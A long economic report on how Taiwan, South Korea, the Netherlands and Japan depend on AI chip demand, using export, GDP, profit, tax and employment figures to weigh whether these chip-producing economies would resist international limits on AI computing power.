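# Chip-producing economies' dependence on AI demand and the politics of limiting computing power

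## What do limits on computing power mean, and who makes AI chips?

Four economies outside the United States do most of the physical work of making the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). Taiwan turns designs into processors, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that sits beside them. The Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan supplies other tools, test equipment and materials. AI demand now drives much of these economies' growth. Governments and researchers have proposed limiting the computing power available for AI because they worry that a rival could use it as a weapon or that it is advancing too fast to control.

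Proposals to limit AI focus on computing power because chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, while software copies easily and researchers change employers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of market concentration across the industry, cites a 2024 argument by Sastry and colleagues that a government can detect computing power, deny it to others, count it, and trace it back through a very narrow supply chain. A limit would therefore fall on a few countries that earn a good part of their income from the trade it would restrain. Whether that leads them to oppose limits is an open question.

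### Compute, training and inference

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Companies buy it mostly as AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, and install thousands of them in data centers. Accelerators differ a good deal in speed, so the research group Epoch AI counts them in equivalents of one chip, Nvidia's H100. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100s.

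Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled within the year. If installation takes about three months, perhaps 16 million of the 20 million were already running. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has since kept doubling about every nine months, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026.

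Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training a model means running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. A large training run occupies many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time it answers a question or writes a program. Much the same hardware can do both.

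The distinction matters because many proposed limits apply only to training. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to reported figures used in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Final training runs use only part of the research half. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments. It also tentatively estimated that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably serves smaller developers, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and many smaller uses. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore apply directly to a small minority of the chips in service. That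 minority could grow, since OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

### One accelerator, from design to server

Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States but owns no chip factories. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes Nvidia as controlling the chip's architecture and software, while a series of other companies do the rest. Akimitsu puts the leading firm's share of AI accelerators at about 86%. AMD, Google and Amazon, also American, design most of the other major accelerators outside China.

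To make the chip, a factory needs lithography machines, which use light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, layer upon layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells EUV machines. It also sells deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print the less demanding layers and older kinds of chip. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML as the largest chip-equipment maker, with revenue of $27.5 billion in 2025, ahead of three American firms and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

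Japan's importance in chipmaking is easy to miss because it is spread across several narrower markets and no single Japanese company is as famous as ASML. Tokyo Electron, Screen Holdings and Kokusai Electric make tools for forming circuits on the wafer, while Disco and Advantest serve the later stages, according to a summary of Japanese equipment sales by TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market-research firm. Advantest holds 65% of the world market for chip-testing equipment (横山, 2026, *半導体検査装置の巨人･アドバンテスト､AIデータセンター向け半導体の需要増を追い風にどこまで伸びるのか*). Three Japanese companies (Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical) have about 90% of the market for EUV-grade photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*.

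Taiwan dominates chip fabrication, mainly through Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC took a record 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to the fuller ranking in 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). These shares cover all contract-made chips, including cheap ones, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI processors. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic fabrication at 92%, but that figure may be out of date, because its source is from 2021 and TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona.

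High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processor, supplies data fast enough that the processor doesn't have to wait for it. Only three firms make HBM in quantity: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue and Samsung had 33%, giving the two Korean firms about five-sixths of the market (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). Samsung may have since overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*), though it inferred this from regional export statistics. AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary memory (DRAM), and the two Korean firms took about two-thirds of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter, based on TrendForce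 figures (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*).

Manufacturers then combine the memory with the processor, usually in Taiwan. TSMC's advanced packaging process, called CoWoS, sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Akimitsu estimates that TSMC does about 90% of this work. A report by South Korea's central bank describes Taiwan as the link between Korean chipmakers and American customers, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). Finally, contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron build the accelerators into servers.

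Akimitsu measures how concentrated each step is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. Cloud computing, the rental of data-center capacity, scores 1,410, design software 2,030, HBM 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. Public argument about monopoly in AI is mostly about the companies that build models, a market that scores only about 1,150.

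These scores do not show how much each producer relies on AI, which differs sharply between production steps. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025 and 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The rest of the wafers went into phones, computers and networking equipment. TSMC's most advanced production lines therefore had other customers in 2025, though Epoch AI expects AI's share to rise as Nvidia's next chips move to a newer process. HBM has almost no use outside AI, but its makers can switch some capacity to ordinary memory. SK hynix did so in 2026 when customer approval of its newest HBM ran late, according to TrendForce.

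Spending on components is also uneven. The same four designers spent about $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before. By the last quarter, memory made up 63% of that spending, packaging 15% and logic 13%, on Epoch AI's central estimates. Akimitsu applies a standard result from economics, that a 1% rise in an input's price raises a product's total cost by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. A 10% rise in the price of HBM would therefore add about 6% to the component bill. Chips need only tiny amounts of the metal gallium, so in Akimitsu's analysis even a steep rise in its price barely alters the cost of a chip, but a halt in supply can stop production. Photoresist is presumably closer to gallium than to HBM. A Korean memory maker can therefore gain a great deal by charging more, while a Japanese materials supplier can gain little that way and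 its power, if it has any, would lie in refusing to sell.

### Three kinds of limit

An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of chips, chipmaking tools or related services to certain buyers or countries, or requires a licence for it. US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are a recent example. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. According to Epoch AI, new US controls then nearly closed the Chinese market, just as American chip designers were sharply increasing their orders. By 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out. The controls shifted sales from Chinese to American buyers, and total sales kept rising, but this happened during a shortage. If demand had been weaker, the makers might not have replaced the lost Chinese orders.

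A compute cap limits the amount of computing power that can be used in a single training run, held by one company or country, or added to the world's stock each year. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter defined the limit by capability and didn't specify a number of operations, but in practice it asked for a temporary cap on training runs. The laboratories carried on. Had they agreed, they could still have bought as many chips as they liked for inference. A cap on yearly additions to the world's stock would be much harsher for chipmakers, because it would in effect limit factory output.

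An international limit is a compute cap or a pause that several states agree on, with a way to check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one. Under the draft, chip production would continue, but inspectors would monitor it. The suggested starting points are HBM production, processor fabrication, packaging, testing, server assembly and the supply of EUV machines. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate nearly all of these activities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a similar regime, with a record of every new AI chip from the factory to an approved data center and a presumption against any transfer to countries outside the agreement.

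People who design limits on computing power see the narrow supply chain as their best asset. Inspectors would have fewer than 20 fabrication plants to watch, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that many steps in chip production have just one manufacturer, while each sensitive item under nuclear controls has between 6 and 59. It concludes that a treaty on AI chips needs only a small group of states to participate actively.

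### The claim and its four conditions

That conclusion is encouraging only if the small group is willing to limit computing power. This report examines the claim that it will not be, because economies that depend on AI demand will resist such limits. The claim is plausible but easy to accept too quickly, because it combines at least four separate propositions that must all hold for a given country and a given limit. The following sections test each one.

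- Exposure must be large. A government will hardly fight for an industry whose decline would barely show in its growth, exports or tax receipts. South Korea looks like the clearest case, with chips at almost half of its exports in October 2026.
- The limit must cause real losses. A rule that sends the same memory to a different customer may cost its maker very little. A cap on output could cost a great deal, or it could raise prices so far that the firms still allowed to sell come out ahead, an extra profit that economists call quota rent.
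- The beneficiaries must be organised. National income does not lobby anyone. Resistance needs a constituency, meaning people and organisations with a shared stake in the policy and some means of influencing it, and a boom can enrich a country without creating one that cares about compute limits in particular.
- The country must have leverage over the decision. ASML's monopoly seems to give the Netherlands a great deal, yet it also gives every other government a single place to apply pressure. Nor is the leverage permanent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that controls built on concentrated chipmaking have a limited window, because China is investing heavily to escape its dependence on foreign suppliers. The producers' bargaining power would shrink along with it.

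## How much of these four economies rests on AI demand?

AI demand now drives national growth in South Korea and Taiwan. It matters much less to the Netherlands and Japan, although both have equipment makers that the whole chip industry needs. This ranking is fairly certain, but the size of the dependence varies widely with the measure used. In South Korea, chips made up 52% of exports in November 2026. The wider electronics industry made up about a fifth of the economy in the first half of the year, and the two big memory makers employed 165,000 people in a country of more than 50 million.

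Dependence on AI demand is hard to measure, partly because trade statistics don't have a category for AI. Customs records list a memory chip the same way whether it is going into an AI server or a phone. Most of the available figures therefore cover chips in general. They can overstate AI demand because they include chips for phones and cars, and they can understate it because they leave out solid-state drives, which store data in AI data centers but which South Korea counts as computers.

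AI demand also raises the price of chips that aren't used for AI. Memory makers have moved capacity to HBM, which leaves less for ordinary memory, according to 박's *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (2026). Samsung can charge a phone maker more because data centers are short of memory. If AI demand collapsed, some of that extra income would disappear too. Ideally, a measure of dependence would compare each economy with the same economy without AI demand. The closest to this is a slump scenario from the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank.

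### South Korea's export boom

Chips made up $62.98 billion of South Korea's $121.64 billion in goods exports in November 2026, the first month in which they passed half of the total, according to 서's *11월 수출 1216억달러 사상 최대⋯반도체 비중 첫 50% 돌파* (2026). Chips were 26% of manufacturing exports in 2025. Their share of all exports rose from 35.5% in the first quarter of 2026 to 41.4% in the second and 46.4% in the third, according to figures from the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade (KIET) in 권's *수출 1조달러 시대 열었지만…반도체 의존도 50% 육박* (2026).

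Total exports were 100.2% higher than in November 2025, and chip exports were 264.9% higher. These growth rates imply that chip exports rose from $17.26 billion to $62.98 billion over the year, and total exports from $60.76 billion to $121.64 billion. Chips therefore accounted for $45.7 billion of the $60.9 billion increase, or 75%.

The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) puts the rise in chip exports at 259%, while Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) and Korea Pro's *South Korea's AI export boom begins to spread beyond semiconductor makers* (2026) both give 264.9%. All three cite the trade ministry. The Korea Times also gives a slightly higher total for November 2025, $61.04 billion, so it may have used a different version of the earlier data, but its figures also yield 75%.

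Computer exports rose 410% to $7.13 billion, mainly because of demand for solid-state drives from AI data centers. Chips and computers together supplied about 85% of the year's increase. All other exports grew by about 22%, which would be strong in a normal year, but oil accounted for some of that growth. Exports of petroleum products rose 87%, and KIET found that higher oil prices had raised their value from August to October while the quantity fell. Car exports fell by 3%. Exports of electrical equipment rose 53%, which 서 links partly to AI, so the boom extends somewhat beyond chips and drives.

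A Bank of Korea study published on 30 November 2026 compared the twelve months to June 2026 with 2023. It found that four memory-related products, including HBM and ordinary DRAM, accounted for about 77% of the increase in total exports, The Korea Times reported. AI-related exports had more than quadrupled. The 77% covers a longer period and a narrower set of products than the 75% above, so the two figures are close partly by chance. Using 2023 as the baseline also makes growth look stronger, because that was a bad year for memory and the industry only recovered in 2024.

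Even so, the study shows that the boom is much more in memory than in other chips. KIET's figures also show this split. In the first nine months of 2026, DRAM exports rose 369% to $169.7 billion, and exports of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, rose 321% to $19.2 billion. Exports of system chips, such as processors, rose only 13% to $40.6 billion.

The boom has made South Korea much more dependent on things it already made, and has done little to create new export industries. The Bank of Korea counted the AI-related products in which the country had a comparative advantage, meaning roughly that it exported more of them than its overall share of world trade would predict. Fifty products met that test in both 2023 and 2025, and they made up 93% of AI-related exports. Three more met it by 2025, with a combined share of 0.2%. These figures come from 홍's *반도체 '집중형 호황'⋯삼전닉스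 매출 3배 뛸 때 고용 6% 늘었다* (2026).

South Korea relies on a narrower range of goods than most large exporters. Its top ten export products made up 50% of its exports in 2024, compared with about 28% in Germany and 27% in China, according to KIET. In the first nine months of 2026, South Korea's share was 66%.

### Korean memory, Taiwanese factories, American buyers

South Korea's AI-related exports look fairly well spread out in customs records. China took 26.8% of them in the year to June 2026, down from 33.3% in 2023, while Taiwan's share rose from 8% to 14.8% and the US share from 9.8% to 15.8%. Im's *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (2026) reports these figures from the same Bank of Korea study.

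But customs records show only where a shipment goes next, and much of the HBM that goes to Taiwan for packaging ends up in the United States. Over the past year, 50% of the memory exports from SK hynix's two main Korean sites went to Taiwan and 41% to China and Hong Kong, leaving at most 9% for the United States and everywhere else. Yet the United States accounted for 69% of the company's revenue last year.

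Taiwan's share of South Korea's memory chip exports rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 28.6% in 2025, according to 박's *AI가 바꾼 반도체 지도…韓 반도체 수출도 중국서 대만으로 이동* (2026), which describes a supply-chain map by the Bank of Korea. China was still the largest market for Korean chips of all kinds in 2025, taking 40% of exports, down from 53% in 2022.

The Bank of Korea concludes that investment decisions in the American AI industry can considerably affect the Korean economy. An American limit on data centers could therefore hurt South Korea badly even if it did not target Korean chips or restrict trade with Korea. Much of the boom also depends on the decisions of a handful of American companies.

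### Why exports, output and jobs disagree

An example shows why the measures are so far apart. Suppose a memory company sells 100 chips at $10 each. It spends $600 on materials and other supplies and $300 on wages, and keeps $100 as profit. Then a shortage doubles the price, but the company still makes 100 chips with the same workers and supplies.

- Exports double, from $1,000 to $2,000.
- Value added, which is sales minus supplies, rises from $400 to $1,400.
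- Profit rises from $100 to $1,100.
- Output doesn't change, because there are still 100 chips.
- Employment doesn't change either, so jobs per dollar of exports fall by half.

All five statements are accurate, but they give very different impressions of how much the country had come to depend on chips. South Korea's boom is a milder version of this. KIET attributes about half of the increase in exports to higher unit prices. The Bank of Korea also judged that prices had raised the chip industry's share of the economy more than quantities had, according to 홍's *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑"* (2026). The contract price of a standard memory chip, 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $45 in July to $51 in November.

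#### Exports and value added

Gross exports overstate what a country earns because they include the value of imported parts. Adding up exports across countries also counts some parts more than once. A stack of HBM counts as a Korean export when it ships to Taiwan, and its value counts again in Taiwan's exports when it ships out inside a server. GDP avoids both problems by counting only the value added in each country.

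On that measure, computers, electronics and optical goods, which include chips, made up 20.7% of South Korea's GDP in the first half of 2026, according to 이's *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'* (2026). The average for 2022 to 2025 was 7.5%. The 2026 share is well below half, the figure for exports, but it is very large for one branch of manufacturing. Nearly all of the rise came within a year.

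Rising prices have also increased how much each dollar of chip sales adds to Korea's economy. The Korean chip industry's value added rose from 18.9% of its output in 2023 to 50.3% in 2024, as memory recovered from its slump, according to Bank of Korea tables in 홍's *반도체 부가가치율 1년 새 2.7배↑⋯고용효과 하락* (2026).

Most of that value stays with the chipmakers. The Bank of Korea estimates that 100 won of AI-related exports creates 18.2 won of value added among domestic suppliers, compared with an average of 34 won for the country's five main export industries. Korean chipmakers buy many of their supplies abroad, and the domestic share fell from 54.5% in 2020 to 40.8% in 2024. A researcher at the bank contrasted this with Taiwan, which can design, make, package and test chips at home and so supplies more of its own needs.

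#### Prices and quantities

In November, the Bank of Korea forecast that South Korea's real GDP would grow 3.9% in 2026, which would be its fastest growth since 2021. The bank had forecast 2.0% in February and raised the figure three times as the chip boom continued. Forecast growth is still only 3.9%, even though exports have doubled, because real GDP leaves out price changes.

The high prices of 2026 affect real growth in the following year. Statisticians calculate GDP growth by weighting each industry's real growth by its share of the economy at current prices. If electronics grows 10% and makes up 10% of the economy, it adds one percentage point to growth. If higher prices have doubled its share to 20%, the same 10% adds two points. This was one reason the bank raised its forecast for 2027 from 2.9% to 4.1%. Its officials deny that the effect is a statistical illusion, which is reasonable,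 because a more valuable industry should count for more. But the industry's larger share also means that a slowdown in memory would now reduce national growth about twice as much as it would have in 2025.

Real GDP doesn't capture changes in purchasing power. When export prices rise faster than import prices, an improvement in the terms of trade, each shipment of memory buys more foreign oil and machinery. South Korea has had three earlier improvements, but the current one is unusual because higher export prices are its main cause, according to a Bank of Korea analysis in 김's *한은 "반도체 수출 호황···내수 파급효과 예년보다 커"* (2026). The bank expected the current improvement to lift consumption and investment more than usual. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, also finds sizeable effects on terms of trade and wealth that differ across countries.

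A gain from higher prices is probably easier to lose than one from higher output. Prices can fall by half within a year or two without anyone closing a factory. Real GDP might then look fairly healthy while national income dropped.

#### Profits and taxes

Profits have grown much faster than anything else, as in the made-up company. In the first three quarters of 2026, the operating profits of South Korea's listed companies rose by 473 trillion won (about $350 billion) from a year earlier, and Samsung and SK hynix accounted for 81% of the increase. An investor who owns a broad spread of Korean shares therefore depends heavily on two companies and one product.

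Tax revenue lags profits. Korean companies settle most of each year's corporate tax the following March and make an interim payment in August. Samsung and SK hynix paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2026, according to 권's *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 상반기 법인세 11.2조…역대 두번째* (2026). That was 167% more than a year earlier but below the first half of 2019, because the payments mainly reflected profits from 2025. The two companies made operating profits of 245 trillion won in the first half of 2026.

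Most of the money should arrive in 2027. The finance ministry expects corporate tax revenue of 216.7 trillion won that year (about $160 billion), more than the 180 trillion won it expects from income tax. *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (Park, 2026) attributes the surge largely to Samsung and SK hynix. The government will therefore probably depend more on chips in 2027 than its 2026 accounts suggest, and a slump in the memory chip market would affect the budget about a year later.

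#### Jobs

The same boom looks small when measured by employment. The combined sales of Samsung and SK hynix were 3.2 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2023, but their workforce grew by 6%, from 156,000 to 165,000.

The Bank of Korea estimates that a billion won of AI-related exports (about $750,000) supports one job directly and 1.5 jobs among suppliers. The average for the five main export industries is 3.2 supplier jobs, and for cars it is 4.3. Higher prices explain some of the gap, since the same number of workers now brings in far more export revenue. But chipmaking would employ few people even at ordinary prices, because it is highly automated. The chip industry accounts for 64.9% of the value added that AI-related exports generate and 16.6% of the jobs.

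The jobs are also concentrated in one area. The region around Seoul produced 82% of the country's chips in 2025. Most Koreans live in places where a fall in memory prices wouldn't close a local factory, though it might eventually cut public spending or the value of their pensions. Bank of Korea officials admit that the boom does little to improve most people's experience of the economy. They expect the benefits to spread as people spend the bonuses and dividends that companies pay, but they don't expect employment to rise much.

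### What an AI slump would cost South Korea

The Bank of Korea has estimated how far memory prices would fall below its main forecast if companies delayed their AI investments, financing became harder, and Chinese makers greatly increased their memory output, all at the same time. 홍's *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"* (2026) reports that the gap would be 15% in 2027 and 51% in 2028.

South Korea's economy would grow by 3.4% in 2027 instead of the 4.1% in the main forecast, and by 2.1% in 2028 instead of 3.0%. Together, these losses would leave it about 1.5% smaller than forecast. That would be noticeable but far from a national disaster, and the country would still grow faster in 2027 than many rich countries do in a good year.

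Real GDP probably understates the damage, though. In the same scenario, exports fall to around $900 billion in 2028, whereas KIET forecasts $1.32 trillion for 2027. The comparison is loose because the two institutions use different models, but the loss of export income looks many times larger than the loss of real output, as one would expect if the main shock is to prices. Tax revenue and profits, which finance ministers and shareholders care about, would presumably suffer most.

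The scenario is only a rough guide to the cost of compute restraint. It includes more memory from China, which is unrelated to a limit on AI. AI investment is also only delayed in the scenario, while a strict international limit could stop a good part of it. A cap on chip production could even raise prices rather than lower them.

The bank's officials think AI has created lasting demand for memory, so even if memory prices fell, they would expect electronics to remain at around 15% of GDP. They say a return to the 9% of 2025 would take very extreme assumptions. A strict and lasting limit on compute might be one of the few events that could cause one.

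### Taiwan's boom in quantities

Taiwan's growth is even more remarkable than South Korea's. On 27 November 2026 its statistics office, the Directorate General of Budget, Accounting and Statistics (DGBAS), forecast growth of 13.28% for 2026. That would be the fastest since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). In August the office had forecast 11.05%, already a 39-year high, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high* (2026). The economy also grew 8.76% in 2025, according to Cedar News' *Taiwan raises 2026 GDP growth projection to 13.28% on strong AI demand* (2026), so the 2026 growth is not a rebound from a bad year.

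The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research expects Taiwan's GDP to grow 12.34% in 2026 and finds that the gains are concentrated among AI-related suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026).

DGBAS attributes the growth mainly to the largest cloud companies building AI data centers, which raises demand for Taiwan's electronics. DGBAS does not estimate how much of the 13.28% comes from AI. Growth of 3% or 4% would ordinarily be good for an economy as rich as Taiwan's, so perhaps nine or ten points come from the electronics boom and its knock-on effects. This estimate is crude, but even half that amount would make Taiwan's growth more dependent on AI than South Korea's.

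In the DGBAS forecast, AI demand reaches the wider economy through exports, investment and household spending. After adjusting for prices, DGBAS expects exports of goods and services to grow by 24%. It expects private investment to grow by 14.9%, partly because chipmakers and their suppliers are adding capacity. Long-term supply agreements, which commit customers to buy set volumes over several years, help support that expansion. Household spending is forecast to grow by a more ordinary 4.7%, helped by company profits, wages and dividends. A fall in AI orders would therefore hit exports first, then construction and equipment purchases, and eventually household spending.

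Taiwan's real growth is more than three times South Korea's, even though South Korea's exports are probably rising faster in dollars than in any earlier year. Much of the difference comes from prices. South Korea is selling somewhat more memory at far higher prices, which adds little to real GDP, while Taiwan is making many more processors and servers. In a slump, Taiwan might therefore lose more production, and South Korea more income per chip.

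DGBAS expects Taiwan's goods exports to reach $938.6 billion in 2026, not far below the $1.16 trillion that KIET expects for South Korea, which has more than twice as many people. The figure overstates what Taiwan earns, because a server that leaves Taiwan may contain Korean memory and other imported parts, but it is a roughly accurate measure of how much business passes through Taiwanese factories.

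TSMC's apparent dependence on AI varies greatly with the measure used. In late 2025, its most advanced wafers were still used mainly for phone and computer chips, but AI accelerators already filled most of its advanced packaging lines. Demand from phone and computer customers would significantly soften the effect of an AI slump on TSMC, but it would not fill those packaging lines.

The government already counts limits on AI among the risks to its economic forecast. DGBAS lists wider US export controls on AI and tighter rules from local governments where people oppose new data centers. It still expects demand to exceed supply and the economy to grow by 6.51% in 2027, which is half the 2026 rate but still strong. This suggests that DGBAS thinks neither risk is very likely to do serious harm.

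### One large company in the Netherlands

Dutch exposure comes mostly from ASML, Europe's largest technology company. Its sales of $27.5 billion in 2025 equal a few percent of Dutch GDP at most, since the economy produces well over $1 trillion a year. Its value added is smaller than its sales because it buys many parts from abroad. Electronics makes up a fifth of the South Korean economy, so even a very bad year for ASML would do the Netherlands far less harm than a slump in memory chips would do South Korea.

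ASML has its headquarters in Veldhoven, next to Eindhoven, and many of its suppliers are nearby. A region that has built its labor market, housing plans and technical education around one company can be very exposed even when the country isn't.

AI's share of ASML's business is hard to measure. The company sells machines to chipmakers, who may use the same machine to make AI accelerators one month and phone processors the next. Its sales also depend more on how quickly chipmakers are expanding than on how much they produce. A chipmaker that has 100 machines, replaces five each year and needs 20% more capacity will order 25. If its output merely stays level, it will order five, and ASML's sales to it will fall by 80%. AI chips are a minority of advanced chip production but probably a much larger part of its growth, so ASML's dependence on AI could be well above AI's share of wafers.

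ASML sells almost nothing in Europe, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Its customers are the big chipmakers of Asia and the United States. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of its DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. A bill in the US Congress could put up to $9 billion of its sales in China at risk, as much as a third of ASML's 2025 revenue as reported by TechInsights.

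The $9 billion sometimes cited first in discussions of what ASML has to lose measures its exposure to export controls, not to AI demand. Chinese factories use DUV machines to make many kinds of chip, including ordinary ones as well as Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The AI boom affects ASML mainly through orders from companies such as TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, which need more capacity for American customers. A ban on sales to China might not affect those orders. A compute cap could shrink them without reducing Chinese orders for machines that make ordinary chips.

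### Japan's many smaller stakes

Japan as a whole is the least exposed of the four to AI demand, although many of its companies benefit from AI. Its economy is worth more than $4 trillion a year, and its exports include cars, ships and machinery. In November 2025 it exported goods worth 9.7 trillion yen (about $63 billion), 6.1% more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Value of Exports and Imports November 2025 (Revised Data)* (2026). South Korea's exports were almost exactly as large that month and had doubled a year later.

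Kyushu, in the south-west, is one of Japan's main chipmaking regions, so if any part of the country's trade depends on chips, Kyushu's should. In November 2025 the region exported 162 billion yen of chips and other electronic parts, 15.6% of its total exports, according to 門司税関's *九州経済圏貿易統計のポイントについて* (2025), a bulletin from the customs office at Moji. Cars were the largest export, at 25.2%. Integrated circuits accounted for 158 billion yen of the electronic parts, according to the office's detailed table, 門司税関 (2025).

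Kyushu's chip exports were growing modestly at the time. Exports of electronic parts rose 10.5% in a year, mostly because of higher sales to Vietnam, while ship exports rose 50%. The region's chip exports came to less than 2% of Japan's national total. These figures are a year old and predate most of the 2026 rise in memory prices, so Kyushu may well depend more on chips now, though its dependence would have to grow a great deal to resemble South Korea's.

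The figures also leave out much of what Japan sells to the chip industry, because chipmaking tools are classed as machinery and photoresist as a chemical. The chip category therefore doesn't capture the exposure of Tokyo Electron, Advantest and the materials makers to AI demand.

These companies depend on AI in different ways. Tokyo Electron's sales of chipmaking tools should behave like ASML's, rising quickly when chipmakers expand and falling quickly when the expansion stops. Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, is probably closer to AI than most, because demand for data-center chips has driven much of its recent growth. Kioxia makes flash memory. South Korea's flash exports rose 321% in the first nine months of 2026, and Kioxia sells into the same world market, so it must have gained from the same high prices. But the contract price of a 128-gigabit flash chip fell from $30.6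 in October to $28.2 in November, so that gain may already be shrinking.

Demand for photoresist is steadier because factories use it up with every wafer and keep buying it even when they stop expanding. Photoresist makers would lose sales if chip production fell, but they probably have a smaller windfall to lose than the memory makers.

Any of these companies might have strong views about limits on computing power, but Japan's government also has to think about carmakers, shipbuilders and many others whose sales don't depend on data centers. That gives it more freedom than the governments of South Korea or Taiwan have.

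### The four economies compared

South Korea and Taiwan clearly meet the first of the four conditions, large national exposure. The Netherlands has one very exposed company and region, and Japan has several exposed companies inside a much larger economy. The table shows the main evidence for each. The Bank of Korea's category of AI-related exports comes closest to isolating AI, but the products it covers, such as memory, also have other uses.

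| Economy | Measure | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Share of exports, November 2026 | 51.8% | Chips for all uses |
| South Korea | Share of export growth since 2023 | About 77% | Four memory-related products, for AI and other uses |
| South Korea | Share of GDP, first half of 2026 | 20.7% | Computers, electronics and optical goods, including chips |
| South Korea | Supplier jobs per billion won of exports | 1.5 | AI-related products; closest to isolating AI |
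| South Korea | Growth lost in a slump, 2027 and 2028 | 0.7 and 0.9 points | Delayed AI investment, together with tighter finance and more Chinese memory |
| Taiwan | GDP growth, 2026 forecast | 13.28% | Whole economy; DGBAS names AI as the main cause but gives no AI share |
| Taiwan | Real export growth, 2026 forecast | 23.96% | All goods and services |
| Netherlands | ASML's revenue, 2025 | $27.5 billion | Chipmaking equipment for all uses |
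| Netherlands | ASML's Chinese sales at risk from a US bill | Up to $9 billion | Exposure to export controls, not to AI demand |
| Japan | Share of Kyushu's exports, November 2025 | 15.6% | Chips and electronic parts, in one chipmaking region |

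## Who gains from the boom, and how can they influence policy?

Chip companies and their shareholders have gained most from the AI boom, followed by governments and a small number of very well-paid workers. Makers of phones and other devices have lost, because they now pay far more for memory. Many of the winners are well organised, but in 2026 their most visible fights were with each other over the profits. No union involved in those fights appears to have taken a public position on limiting computing power.

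### How the profits divide

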